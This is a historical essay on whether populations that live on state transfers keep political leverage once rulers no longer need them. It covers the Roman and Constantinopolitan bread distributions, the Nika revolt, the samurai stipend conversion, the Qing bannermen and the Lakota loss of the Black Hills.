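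Herodian, in a history translated in 1961, says instead that Cleander had hoarded the grain himself, and that the crowd demanded his execution. Imperial cavalry massacred the protesters and chased them back into Rome, where people threw stones and roof tiles at the horsemen until they fled. Infantry stationed in the city then joined the crowd. According to Herodian, the emperor's sister warned him of the danger, and he sent Cleander's head out to the people on a spear. Kelly accepts the view that Herodian reworked Dio's account and probably made up the roof tiles. But in both versions the crowd had help from people inside the regime, so its success is weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

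Crowds did worse when their demands had nothing to do with food. When Nero divorced his wife Octavia, people protested and then, on a rumour that he had taken her back, carried her statues through the city. Soldiers drove them off with whips and drawn weapons. Another crowd tried to save a murdered master's slaves, many of them plainly innocent, after the Senate condemned them to death. Nero lined the road with troops, and the executions went ahead. Kelly cites Erdkamp (2002), who argues that the authorities seldom met riots with violence unless the crowd threatened to interfere in an unstable political situation. If Erdkamp is right, rulers tolerated protests about food more readily than attempts to influence other decisions.

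### Why emperors with soldiers courted the crowd

Emperors kept permanent troops in Rome, and many modern historians have concluded that these troops could easily crush a riot. Emperors still worked hard to please the city's population, as Yavetz described in *Plebs and Princeps* (1969), and Kelly asks why they did so.

He answers that the Roman elite doubted both that force would work and that a good ruler should use it. Ancient authors expected the authorities to respond to every riot, but preferred that a respected leader calm the crowd with a speech or a letter. They thought it wrong to send soldiers against people who had only shouted insults. Most accepted force against a violent crowd, though some eastern writers wanted rulers to try everything else first.

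They also thought that soldiers might suffer heavy losses. In these accounts, troops usually did well in open squares, but in narrow streets rioters could attack them from the roofs. Herodian writes that in 238 soldiers had to set fire to houses to drive rioters out, and that the fire destroyed a huge part of the city. Later writers claim that a revolt by workers at the Rome mint killed 7,000 soldiers, a figure Kelly finds rather high.

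In Acemoglu's simple model, repression always succeeds at a known cost. The ancient writers Kelly discusses believed that repression would succeed in the end, but that nobody could predict the damage, which might extend to much of Rome. Grain was cheap by comparison, so emperors had reason to keep paying for it even after they had dealt with the latest riot.

Most of this evidence comes from the elite or from people who shared their education and outlook. They often wrote decades or centuries after the events and mentioned riots mainly when these affected high politics. Their judgement of a ruler also shaped their stories. In the accounts Kelly surveys, only rulers the writers despised massacre people for shouting, and those rulers never calm a crowd by speaking to it. These accounts are therefore unreliable evidence of how often riots succeeded, what rioters wanted, or whether ordinary Romans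 missed their elections.

These accounts are better evidence of what the elite feared. An emperor who believed that a riot might burn down Rome had reason to buy grain, whether or not he was right. Kelly suggests that this belief helps explain the efforts to win over the crowd and prevent riots.

Public entertainment also made it easier for people to protest. Romans gathered regularly at the theatre and the races, where they expected the emperor to listen to their shouted requests. The protest against Tiberius took place at the theatre, and the march against Cleander began at the races. Recipients of a transfer often lack such a place to meet and organise.

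### Whether bread bought off the people

The phrase "bread and circuses" (*panem et circenses*) comes from a poem that the satirist Juvenal wrote in the early second century AD. He describes the fall of Sejanus, who ran Rome for Tiberius until the emperor had him executed in AD 31. Juvenal says that the crowd cheering Sejanus's death would have hailed him as emperor within the hour if his plot had succeeded. He adds that the people gave up their oversight of the state long ago, once they no longer had votes to sell. They used to hand out high office and legions, but now the populace, in Devereaux's translation, "wishes anxiously for two things: bread and circuses".

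In Juvenal's account, the people first lose their votes, then stop caring about public affairs, and are left wanting only bread and circuses. Many readers have instead taken him to mean that Romans traded their freedom for food and entertainment. Some thirty lines later he writes of an unnamed man who broke the Romans and brought them under his whip, which suggests conquest more than bribery. The poem mocks people for praying for things that will ruin them, including power, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary Romans thought.

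Devereaux argues that the history does not fit the bribery story either. Voters had already won the grain through their own laws, and Caesar, who did most to destroy the Republic, reduced the number of recipients. Devereaux thinks Romans accepted one-man rule because they were exhausted by civil war, which lasted, with pauses, from 91 to 31 BC. He estimates that Italy supplied up to 170,000 soldiers a year on average in those years, though he calls the estimate sloppy and thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Political killings, confiscations and food shortages made things worse. By the end, hardly anyone could remember the Republic working well, and Augustus offered peace.

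This is a convincing case against bread as the cause of the Republic's fall. Exhaustion explains less about the period that followed, since people were rioting over consular elections again within about ten years of the peace. Exhaustion also leaves open whether the grain kept people quiet once they had lost their votes. Fronto, writing in the mid-second century, thought it did. He said that grain and entertainment did more than anything else to keep a hold on the Romans, and praised an emperor for understanding this.

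Emperors may also have given for reasons other than keeping order. Kelly cites Veyne's *Le pain et le cirque* (1976) on euergetism, the custom of rich and powerful people giving gifts to their city. Romans believed deeply in this custom, so an emperor who stopped giving would have failed at part of his role, even if nobody rioted.

Fear of riots and a duty to give would each have led emperors to continue the grain distribution, and the surviving accounts do not separate the two motives. Augustus considered abolishing the distribution but decided against it, so his case does not show what would have happened if he had. By the time Fronto wrote, nobody alive had voted in a Roman consular election, so emperors had no need to buy those votes with grain.

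## What the chronicles record of the bread distribution at Constantinople

Emperors also gave out free bread in Constantinople, the eastern capital that Constantine dedicated in 330. He began the distribution in 332, and it ended in 618, while the empire was losing Egypt and its grain. Crowds helped bring down emperors both before and after 618, so we can ask what happened to people's influence once the free bread ended.

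### Who received Constantine's bread

Voters at Rome had won their grain from politicians who wanted their support, but Constantine faced no elections and gave the bread on his own initiative. The historian Jean-Michel Carrié explains, in a conference abstract in Boğaziçi University's *Provisioning of Late Antique Constantinople* (2022), that Constantine wanted to present his city as a second Rome and attract settlers who would build houses. The wheat came from Egypt, and Lenski notes in *Feeding a Young Capital* that Constantine diverted it from the supply that had helped feed Rome.

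The distribution provided 80,000 portions a day. The historian Anthony Kaldellis, in *The Cambridge Companion to Constantinople* (Bassett, 2022), estimates that this could feed 150,000 to 240,000 people, depending on what a portion was. That was more than the city's population in 332, but less than its population in the mid-fifth century.

People needed a bronze token to collect the bread. These tokens first went to immigrants who built or owned a house in the city, and they soon circulated more widely. Recipients did not have to be poor, so a homeowner could eat free bread while a poor lodger paid for it. Palace staff drew their bread from the same total, which left less for ordinary citizens. Carrié thinks Constantine did this deliberately, because he wanted fewer ordinary recipients but could not acceptably abolish their bread in a city that was supposed to rival Rome. Constantine also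 left out the cheap oil, wine and meat that people received at Rome. Carrié estimates that Egypt delivered far more grain than the whole city needed.

Recipients had to buy the rest of their food, so most must have had another income. Like the recipients at Rome, many did not depend on transfers in the strict sense.

### The riots of 342 and 409

In 342 Constantius II, Constantine's son, ordered the general Hermogenes to expel Paul, a bishop with many supporters in the city. *Paul is again ejected from the Church by Constantius*, a chapter of the church historian Socrates's fifth-century history, reports that when Hermogenes tried to remove Paul with soldiers, a crowd set fire to the general's house, dragged him through the city and killed him. Constantius rode from Antioch and expelled Paul. He then cut the city's daily wheat allowance of nearly 80,000 measures by more than 40,000.

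The crowd lost its bishop, and Constantius punished the riot by halving the city's free bread. The cut affected token-holders who had stayed at home as well as those who had rioted. He could not have punished people this way if they had bought all their own bread, so the transfer gave him leverage over them.

Socrates does not say here whether Constantius ever restored the ration. Kaldellis compares the full 80,000 portions with the population of the mid-fifth century, so he seems to assume that an emperor had restored the ration by then. Skinner argues in *Violence at Constantinople in A.D. 341–2 and Themistius, Oration 1* (2015) that the riot prompted the philosopher Themistius to compose a speech to Constantius about a ruler's love of mankind, perhaps as early as March 342, very soon after the riot. Even if Skinner is right, the speech would not show that Constantius restored any of the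 bread.

The government responded very differently to a riot over food in 409. Grain ships from Alexandria were late, and hungry people burned the headquarters of Monaxius, the city prefect, and dragged his carriage through the streets. The government diverted grain meant for other cities to Constantinople and reorganised the supply. Monaxius set up an emergency fund, partly with senators' money, to buy grain in future shortages. A law of January 409 exempted shipmasters from certain taxes, and another law imposed the death penalty on those who left the direct route and sold the state's cargo.

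This difference fits Erdkamp's view of how rulers treated food protests at Rome, but the two riots also differed in other ways. The rioters of 409 destroyed property but did not kill a general. Theodosius II was a child, and the ministers who governed for him may have been less willing to risk a fight. They could also satisfy the crowd by diverting grain from other cities.

### The Nika revolt

In January 532 a crowd nearly replaced the emperor Justinian. One of the most detailed accounts is in the *Chronicon Paschale*, a chronicle that an unknown author compiled in Constantinople about a century later. Mary and Michael Whitby have translated it with notes.

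The revolt began with the circus factions, the Blues and the Greens, who were organised supporters of rival chariot teams and led the crowd's chants to the emperor at the races in the Hippodrome. They were usually enemies, but they joined forces when Justinian refused to spare two condemned men. The crowd also included visitors who had come to the capital to complain about John the Cappadocian, the minister in charge of taxes. None of these demands concerned bread, and the revolt continued even after Justinian dismissed John and two other officials.

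On Sunday 18 January Justinian entered the Hippodrome carrying a Gospel book and swore to pardon everyone. Some people cheered him, but others chanted, "You are forsworn, ass." After he withdrew, the crowd found Hypatius, a nephew of an earlier emperor, and proclaimed him emperor in the Forum of Constantine. About 250 young Greens arrived in breastplates, hoping to open the palace for him. According to the historian Procopius, the palace guards wanted to stay neutral until they could see who would win.

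Hypatius, whom the crowd supported against Justinian, expected the emperor to recover control, so he secretly sent a message that he had gathered the emperor's enemies in one place. A palace secretary wrongly told the messenger that Justinian had fled. Hypatius seemed to relax and listen to the cheers only after this.

A palace eunuch named Narses then slipped out with money and bribed some of the Blues, who began chanting for Justinian. Greens threw stones at them. Loyal troops and some guards the palace had also bribed attacked the Hippodrome from several entrances and killed people at random. The chronicler estimates 35,000 dead, while other ancient writers give figures from 30,000 to 80,000. The Whitbys cite a modern estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 for the city's population. If that estimate and the chronicler's count are both right, the troops killed the equivalent of about a tenth of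 the city in one day. Ancient casualty figures are often unreliable, but all the accounts describe a massacre.

Narses bought off only part of the crowd, which cost far less than giving in to everyone. Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not include this tactic.

Justinian afterwards built bakeries, granaries and a cistern inside the palace in case of further popular unrest. These made him less dependent on the city, since he could hold out longer if a crowd surrounded the palace. Although the people had failed to choose their ruler, the chronicler mentions no cut to their bread, and emperors continued the distribution for another 86 years.

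### The end of the free bread in 618

Persian armies entered Egypt in 616, and Alexandria surrendered in 619. In 618, according to the *Chronicon Paschale*, the government began charging recipients 3 coins for each loaf. Once everyone had paid, it stopped the distribution completely that August. Kaldellis dates the end of the distribution to 619.

The coins charged for a loaf were almost certainly folles, the copper coins that people used for small purchases, though some historians have taken them to be gold solidi. A bath attendant earned about three solidi a year, as Martínez Carrasco (2023) notes in *Un episodio iconoclasta durante el reinado de Heraclio*, so nobody could have paid that much for a loaf. The Whitbys point out that bread had already sold for 3 folles during a famine in 463. After 150 years of inflation, the charge may have been close to an ordinary price. If so, recipients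 had lost most of the value of the transfer before the government stopped it.

The chronicler mentions no protest, but this is weak evidence that people accepted the loss quietly. According to Martínez Carrasco, James Howard-Johnston attributes the chronicle to people close to the patriarch Sergius, the city's chief bishop and an ally of the emperor Heraclius. Martínez Carrasco also thinks the chronicler copied some entries from official bulletins. A writer with these ties had good reason to leave out a riot that would embarrass the government.

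Even if recipients had rioted in 618, they might not have saved the bread distribution, because Heraclius had very little grain to give them. In 409 the government could satisfy a crowd by sending for grain from elsewhere, but in 618 it was losing Egypt, which grew most of it. Another chronicler, Nicephorus, reports that the loss of Egyptian grain caused a famine.

Heraclius also spoke of moving the capital to Carthage about this time. Martínez Carrasco suggests he may have meant this as a threat, to make Sergius contribute church money to the war. This reverses the exit game of Clark and colleagues, because the ruler was the one who could leave, and the city would have lost a court that paid many of its wages.

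### The riot of 626

The chronicler places another dispute over bread in May 626, when Heraclius was away fighting the Persians. An official named John, nicknamed Seismos ("Earthquake"), wanted to give soldiers the bread rations of the scholae, palace guards who had become largely ceremonial. He also planned to raise the price of a loaf from 3 folles to 8.

On 14 May the guards and many others gathered in Hagia Sophia and chanted against John. Sergius promised to satisfy them if they let the service go ahead. An even larger crowd came the next day and demanded that John take no further part in public affairs. Sergius went up into the pulpit with several officials, including Alexander, the praetorian prefect. The authorities removed John from his post, and people destroyed his portraits at once. Alexander told the crowd that they would get their bread from him from then on. The chronicler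 ends the story with the words "And God destroyed his plan."

The guards had been easy to threaten when they had no allies. Procopius alleges that Justinian once got them to give up their pay by threatening to send them to war. In 626 John's price rise would have hurt everyone who bought bread, so the townspeople sided with the guards.

Historians disagree about whether this riot happened in 615 or 626. Kyra Ericsson argued for 615 in 1968, since the church festival fell on 14 May in both years. She thought it odd that people would riot over rations eight years after the government abolished free bread, and with enemy armies nearby. The Whitbys answer that the guards' rations may have survived the general abolition, and that the 3-folles price fits the charge of 618. Heraclius had also just sent troops back to defend the city, which would explain whom John was trying to feed. Martínez Carrasco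 adds that Heraclius was still in the city in 615 and would probably have answered the crowd himself, although Bonus, the commander he left in charge in the 620s, is strangely absent from the story.

The arguments for the later date are stronger, and the date matters for the question of leverage. If the riot happened in 615, the crowd won a concession but lost all its free bread three years later. If it happened in 626, people who had already lost their free bread could still bring down an official and stop a price rise. They were in a strong position, however, because the government could not risk a hostile population inside the walls. A Persian army was approaching the strait opposite the city, and the Avars, a people from beyond the Danube, began a siege about seven weeks later.

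### Whether people's influence depended on the bread

Kaldellis argues that no regime in Constantinople could claim legitimacy without the vocal consent of the city's people, and that many regimes fell when the people withdrew it. He argues at book length that the eastern empire was still a Roman republic, in the old sense of a community that existed for the common good. In his account, the emperor was the custodian of its palaces and revenues, and the Roman people could take back the power they had given him.

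His argument covers the period from about 500 to 1204, mostly after the free bread had ended. In 1042, for example, the emperor Michael V exiled Zoe, the popular empress who had adopted him, and a crowd attacked the palace. Michael brought Zoe back and showed her to the people in the Hippodrome, but they would not accept him, and another crowd proclaimed her sister Theodora. He fled to a monastery, but his opponents dragged him out and had him blinded. In 1185 a crowd made Isaac Angelos emperor and killed his predecessor. The Nika revolt looks like an exception, because Justinian sent troops against the people and kept his throne.

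By 1042 the government had not distributed free bread for more than four centuries, so people could influence the choice of ruler without this transfer. They still expected emperors to keep food affordable. Raymond Van Dam, in the same *Companion*, describes how Nikephoros II, who ruled from 963 to 969, sold grain at a profit during a shortage until public shame made him release more. Charity partly replaced the old distribution. Romanos I, who died in 948, left instructions to give out 30,000 loaves a day at his tomb.

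It is harder to say whether losing the bread weakened the people. Plague and war had reduced the population of Constantinople by perhaps 90 percent before it recovered, so the crowd of 1042 came from a very different city. Its members mostly lived by trades, crafts and services and bought their food, so their success is little evidence of what people who live on transfers could do. The surviving accounts of the earlier riots do not identify which rioters held bread tokens either. Chroniclers also had little reason to record petitions that emperors ignored, so the chronicles make the people look more powerful than they were.

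Other historians think Kaldellis goes too far. According to *Byzantine Political Theory*, a thesis at Tufts University, the people had no formal role in politics, and armies and elites also helped to choose emperors. On this view the emperor was fully sovereign. People could challenge him by appealing to Christian and classical ideas of good rule, but power often decided the result. This objection is strong because people who can remove a ruler only by rioting risk another massacre each time and have no regular control over what he does between riots.

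*The secret to Byzantium's success*, a review of Kaldellis's work in Engelsberg Ideas, criticizes him instead for understating the empire's social and economic conflicts. Van Dam describes how provincial magnates, churches and monasteries absorbed peasants' land, and how emperors made this worse by granting large landowners tax immunities. The people of the capital could bring down an emperor, but they did not prevent this, and they had much more say over who ruled than over how he governed the provinces.

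Historians have also found limits on the power of Ottoman sultans and Ming emperors. China's political ideas did not come from Rome, so these limits may have a more general cause.

Living beside the palace was probably one of the people's main advantages, because a crowd could reach the emperor long before the field armies could arrive from Thrace and Asia Minor. The Hippodrome adjoined the palace, and a spiral stair led from the palace to the rooms behind the emperor's box. Kaldellis notes that by the later fifth century most of the 3,500 guards of the scholae were ceremonial, and only about 300 other guards were ready for battle.

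The Egyptians who grew the city's grain had no such advantage. According to Van Dam, the government took extra grain from Egypt during a shortage between 578 and 582 and caused a shortage there. The growers had less influence than the people who received grain in the capital, although Emerson's formula suggests that they should have had great power because the capital needed what they produced. They were scattered and far away, and no emperor visited Egypt after Constantinople was founded.

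Elites wanted the crowd's acclamation, because an emperor or usurper needed people to chant for him in public. When Zeno died in 491, the people used the occasion to demand a "true" Roman as his successor. The circus factions made such demands easier to organise because they already had members, meeting places and practice at chanting together. But they also gave Narses a group he could bribe in 532.

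Crowds usually also needed an alternative ruler, and they found candidates among the elite, such as Hypatius in 532 and two empresses in 1042. In 626 they wanted only to remove an official, and the patriarch and the prefect were willing to let that happen. A united elite with loyal troops nearby would have been much harder to pressure.

Emperors sometimes needed the people as soldiers too. The city's civilians were normally not allowed to carry weapons, but when the field armies rebelled in 602 and 1047, Kaldellis writes, the emperors had to raise a militia from them and trust them to stay loyal. In 602 the people turned against the emperor Maurice, and he lost his throne.

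## Case histories of provisioned groups that rulers stopped needing

Most people in Constantinople could still earn a living from their trades after the free bread ended. Other groups had fewer alternatives. Japan's samurai and China's bannermen were hereditary soldiers who kept receiving pay after their rulers had found other troops. The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, received food from the United States while it wanted peace with them, and became completely dependent on it after the army disarmed them.

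When a ruler keeps paying soldiers after he no longer wants them to fight, their pay becomes a transfer. These cases are therefore closer than Rome or Constantinople to that of a population that depends on transfers and that its rulers don't need.

### Japan's samurai

In 1868 men from four domains in south-western Japan overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a new government in the emperor's name. Most of them were samurai. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* puts the samurai class at 5 or 6 percent of some 30 million people, or at least 1.5 million including families. Samurai received hereditary stipends from their lords, mostly in rice. The stipends and the lord's own income together made up about 70 percent of a domain's spending, according to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*.

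The new government cut its enemies' stipends first. By January 1870 the shogun's own retainers had lost about 82 percent of theirs. The government also told every domain to reduce its samurai's pay, and many domains cut the stipends of the highest-ranking men to a tenth of their former level while sparing the lowest-ranking. Sakeda and Akita note that even the victorious domains cut stipends. By August 1871 total stipends nationwide had fallen by 38 percent.

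Debt is a better explanation for these early cuts than conscription, which had not yet started. The domains owed about 78 million yen, more than two years of their revenue. In August 1871 the government abolished the domains and took over the stipends. The National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)* explains that this greatly increased what the treasury had to pay.

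In January 1873 the government began replacing the samurai with a conscription law that opened the army to men of every class. At the end of that year it put a progressive tax on stipends and assigned the proceeds to the army, so samurai helped to pay for the troops who replaced them. It also offered to buy out anyone with a stipend below 100 koku of rice (18,000 litres) a year. A samurai who accepted gave up a hereditary stipend for six years' worth of payments, half in cash and half in bonds. About 95,000 accepted in the next three years, but many were already poor and spent the money on living costs.

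In August 1876 the Japanese government made it compulsory for samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds. According to Nakamura, stipends then took about a third of government revenue. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, puts the share at up to half around 1873. The government issued bonds worth 174.6 million yen to 313,517 people and stopped paying stipends. The size of each bond depended on the old stipend, and people with smaller stipends received better terms.

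| Old stipend per year | People | Average bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 6% | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 7% | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 35,304 | 265 yen | 10% | about 100% |

Converting the samurai stipends into bonds cut the government's yearly payments by about 35 percent. Most of the saving came from the rich, who could afford it. The 519 people in the top group, most of them former lords, held 18 percent of all the bonds. A typical lower samurai received 29 yen of interest a year, while a poor family needed 100 to 120 yen. The interest came to 8 sen a day, a third of a labourer's daily wage of 24 sen. Since the interest nearly matched the old stipend, these families could not have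 lived on the stipend alone by 1876 either. The cuts of 1868 to 1871 had probably hurt many of them more than the conversion did.

Inflation then reduced what the bonds were worth. In September 1875 the government had switched stipends from rice to cash, partly to protect itself against rising rice prices. That left recipients with a fixed sum. Bond prices collapsed in the inflation that followed the civil war of 1877, and many former samurai sold their bonds. Nakamura's figures for 1882–83, which cover 31 percent of the bonds, show that former samurai still held only 17.8 percent of the original amount and had mortgaged much of that. This is a discouraging precedent for giving people capital in place of an income, though the bonds were too small to live on from the start.

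The former lords did far better than their retainers. They were no more useful to the new state as soldiers, but they had allies in the government. Iwakura Tomomi, one of its leaders, helped them pool their bonds in their own bank, which lent to the government and paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent a year. Another leader, Kido Takayoshi, had delayed the conversion because he thought it too harsh on the lords and the higher samurai. The final terms were slightly better for the very largest recipients and slightly worse for the lower samurai.

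### Why the samurai revolts failed to save the stipends

Samurai knew how to fight, so they should have posed a stronger threat of revolt than almost any other group of recipients. Several risings broke out in the 1870s. The largest began in 1877 in Satsuma, one of the domains that had brought the government to power. The government took eight months to suppress it and did not restore the stipends.

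Samurai Archives reports that many scholars see the loss of stipends and other privileges as the main cause of these revolts, but Satsuma fits this explanation poorly. Its samurai held 92 percent of the bonds that paid 10 percent interest, so most of them lost little or nothing in the conversion. Saigo Takamori, who led the Satsuma revolt, had enthusiastically supported a plan to cut samurai stipends by a third and buy out the rest when he was a minister in 1872. He left the government in 1873 after it rejected an invasion of Korea, for which it would have needed samurai again. In March 1876 the government banned samurai from carrying swords. The rebels may have cared more about losing their place in the state than about losing money.

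Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that elites will use force when it costs them less than paying. The government had an army that no longer depended on samurai. Most former samurai stayed out of the fighting, and some served in the army and police that put the revolt down. The government could therefore fight one region at a time, which was much easier than facing the whole class.

The Meiji government treated farmers more carefully than samurai. When it took over the domains' debts, it cancelled more than half of what the domains owed to Japanese lenders. But it let the domains repay over 3.68 million yen that farmers had advanced as tax, because it feared armed risings if the advances went unpaid. In January 1877, after farmers had rioted over the new land tax, it lowered the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent of the land's value. The government lived mainly on this tax, so it still needed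 farmers after it had stopped needing samurai. Farmers were also far more numerous, which would have made them harder to suppress even if they had paid nothing. They still did not get everything they wanted, and in 1884 the government dropped its promise to eventually reduce the tax to 1 percent.

### What the samurai kept

Former samurai still ran Japan after they lost their stipends in 1876. Some held most of the highest offices, and others became local officials, teachers, soldiers and policemen. Former samurai also led much of the opposition. Itagaki Taisuke, who had resigned in the same dispute as Saigo, led a movement for an elected parliament, and Japan adopted a constitution in 1889.

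Abei Iwane was a samurai from a domain that had fought against the new government. In January 1874 he wrote an angry letter to his prefectural governor, who was preventing him from giving up his stipend. The governor probably wanted to keep samurai out of poverty. Abei answered that unearned income weakened them, and that giving it up would earn them the right to argue with the government over policy. He later sat in the lower house of parliament and became its vice-president in 1893. Sakeda and Akita warn that he was unusual. Only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to surrender their stipends, and he was the only one of them who refused the governor's help.

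Nakamura finds that only a small part of the samurai class obtained official posts, and that most became wage earners or fell into poverty. The first parliament, which met in 1890, did little for them because only men who paid at least 15 yen a year in direct national tax could vote, about 1 percent of the population. A family living on 29 yen of interest could not qualify. The samurai who kept political influence owed it to their education, administrative experience and connections with the men in power. None of these came from the stipend itself, and a population that had only ever received payments would not have them.

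### The Qing bannermen

The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century with an army organised into units called banners, and ruled it as the Qing dynasty until 1912. Membership was hereditary and covered whole families. By the nineteenth century there were about 300,000 banner soldiers and perhaps six million banner people, a little over 1 percent of China's population. An ordinary cavalryman in Beijing was due 36 taels (ounces) of silver a year and over a tonne of grain. The state largely created the banner people's dependence on this pay by barring bannermen from trade and crafts. The number of soldiers' posts hardly grew, so families shared one man's pay among more and more people.

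The Qing dynasty needed its banner troops less once the conquest was over, because it could also use a larger army of Chinese troops who were paid about half as much. The Fairbank Center's *Zhao Quan Adds a Salary* describes a man in Guangzhou who wanted his son in the banners around 1800 because soldiers there earned a good salary and did little fighting. According to Lumen Learning, the court turned to regional militias under the Chinese official Zeng Guofan after rebels defeated the regular forces in the mid-nineteenth century.

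The Qing emperors kept paying most bannermen for more than a century after their military value had declined. The emperors were Manchus and filled about half of the top posts in the capital with bannermen, so they had non-military reasons to support the group. When money ran short, they first removed the members with the weakest claim on them, the Chinese families, who had probably been the largest group in the banners before the 1750s. The Qianlong emperor began to discharge them in large numbers in 1754, which freed posts for Manchus and Mongols.

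In the early nineteenth century the Qing court moved some Beijing households to Shuangcheng, in Manchuria. According to *State-Sponsored Inequality*, the first 53 families moved during a fiscal crisis over the cost of the banners. They received land, and the state forbade its sale to outsiders. Manchus still owned 83 percent of the farmland there well after the dynasty fell. Bannermen in the cities had only their stipends, which the court cut by 30 to 40 percent in the later nineteenth century. It also replaced grants for weddings and funerals with loans. In 1865 it allowed bannermen to leave and earn their own living, but few did.

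Revolution broke out in 1911. The republicans wanted the emperor to abdicate quickly, so in 1912 they promised to keep paying the soldiers' stipends until they had found the banner people another living. The promise had no end date, but the new government's reason for making it disappeared as soon as the emperor stepped down, which is a simple case of the commitment problem.

Rhoads, in *Manchus and Han*, traces what happened in each city. Garrisons that had fought the revolution to the end, such as those in Xi'an and Nanjing, lost their stipends at once. Those that had negotiated a surrender did only a little better:

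- In Jingzhou, the republicans promised poor bannermen six months of rations and delivered three, then added 20,000 dollars in relief.
- In Hangzhou, they paid for the two months they had promised and agreed to three more.
- In Chengdu, the payments lasted a year at most.
- In Guangzhou, the new rulers agreed to pay 73,000 dollars a month and keep a unit of trained banner troops. They disbanded the unit after three months and gave each soldier who handed in a weapon 10 dollars. From April 1912 each person received 80 cents a month, and in the summer of 1913 even that stopped.

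Being close to the government slowed Beijing bannermen's loss of their stipends but did not prevent it. They kept the stipends until 1924. They made up 20 to 25 percent of the capital's population and, at first, most of the Palace Guard, one of the largest military units there. Yuan Shikai, the republic's president, also wanted their support. In 1914 he wrote the abdication agreements into his constitution as "effective forever without change", and he repeated the pledge in 1915 as he prepared to make himself emperor. Each banner sent a delegate to the convention that elected him. But the government had already stopped the grain stipends by then, and it reduced the silver ones after Yuan died in 1916. By the early 1920s a soldier received about ten debased copper dollars three times a year.

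A separate agreement promised the deposed emperor four million dollars a year. He never received the full amount, but he kept his title and his palace until 1924. As in Japan, the people at the top of the old order kept much more than the soldiers below them.

Many banner people became very poor. Some starved or froze in the first winter after the revolution, and in Beijing Manchus came to dominate rickshaw-pulling. Generations of legal bans on ordinary trades had left them with few skills to sell, and those in Manchuria who had been able to farm and fish coped better. The sociologist Sidney Gamble, who surveyed Beijing in the late 1910s, thought instead that many would rather starve than work. Some in Beijing found state jobs, and in the 1920s more than three-quarters of the city's 10,000 policemen had banner status. As a group, banner people lost their political influence much faster than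 their stipends, since the republic abolished most of their reserved offices at once but stipends in Beijing lasted another twelve years.

### The Lakota and the Black Hills

The United States had never relied on the Lakota as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. It wanted them to stop fighting, and later wanted their land. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980).

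In 1866 and 1867 Sioux forces under Red Cloud fought to keep settlers off their territory. The war ended with the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, in which the United States reserved a large area, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux alone. No later sale of this land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The government also promised food rations, but only for four years, while the Sioux learned to farm. After the right to rations expired in 1872, Congress kept providing them, spending more than a million dollars in each of the next two years, but it could now end them without breaking the treaty.

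In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that the Black Hills held gold. The government offered six million dollars for them, but Sioux leaders wanted at least 70 million. President Grant then secretly ordered the army to stop keeping miners out. That winter officials told the Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by 31 January 1876 or be treated as enemies. The weather made this impossible, and the army attacked. The Sioux won at the Little Bighorn in June, but those who later surrendered had to give up their horses and weapons. Without these they could not hunt the shrinking buffalo herds, and they depended on government food to survive.

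In August 1876 Congress voted to provide no more food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds. Commissioners arrived the next month with an already written agreement that offered rations for as long as the Sioux needed them. The existing treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign. Only about 10 percent did, but Congress made the agreement law in February 1877.

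Constantius had cut Constantinople's bread to punish a riot that was already over, whereas Congress threatened the Sioux with hunger to get their land. The threat worked because the Sioux had lost both their other source of food and their means of fighting. They kept their rations but lost the land that could have supported them and the right to refuse its sale, so the continued rations alone do not make this a success for them.

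The law eventually helped the Sioux, but very slowly. They could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost the resulting case in 1942. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed award at more than $2 billion and describes the Sioux as among the poorest people in the country.

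### The bias in choosing groups that lost

The samurai, the bannermen and the Lakota are well known because they lost so much. Groups that kept collecting payments after rulers stopped needing them attract less attention, so a search for examples will tend to miss them, a problem researchers call selection on the outcome. These three cases show that a hereditary payment can disappear within ten years and that a solemn promise may not protect it, but they don't show how often this happens.

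Union veterans of the American Civil War are a counterexample. The government no longer needed most of them as soldiers after 1865, but in 1890 Congress extended pensions to veterans who could no longer do manual work, even if their disability had nothing to do with the war. Unlike the three losing groups, these men could vote out the people who paid them, and both parties wanted their support. Their success suggests that political power can protect a payment after the service has ended, though they also benefited from public gratitude and a rich treasury.

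The losing groups had other disadvantages besides being unnecessary. The samurai and the bannermen lost their stipends after a revolution, and new rulers often repudiate the old regime's obligations. But in Japan the victors also cut their own side's stipends, which suggests that the expense and the fact that samurai were no longer needed mattered too. The bannermen are weaker evidence that being needed matters, because they kept most of their pay through a long decline in their usefulness and lost it when power passed to people who had no ties to them.

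### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers who neglect soldiers they can do without might concede more when they need many. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied army size in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply far more men. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less desirable. On this account, ordinary men's military value rose and fell with technology, regardless of what the men did.

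The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni connect this need to what governments gave people. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century. To make people willing to fight, elites provided more public goods, took less for themselves and encouraged a shared national identity. Onorato and colleagues differ somewhat on timing. They find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised, which suggests the later railways mattered more.

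Some cases fit the idea that conscription won people the vote well, though neither finding establishes it. Britain began conscription in 1916, when many of the men it called up could not vote, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam.

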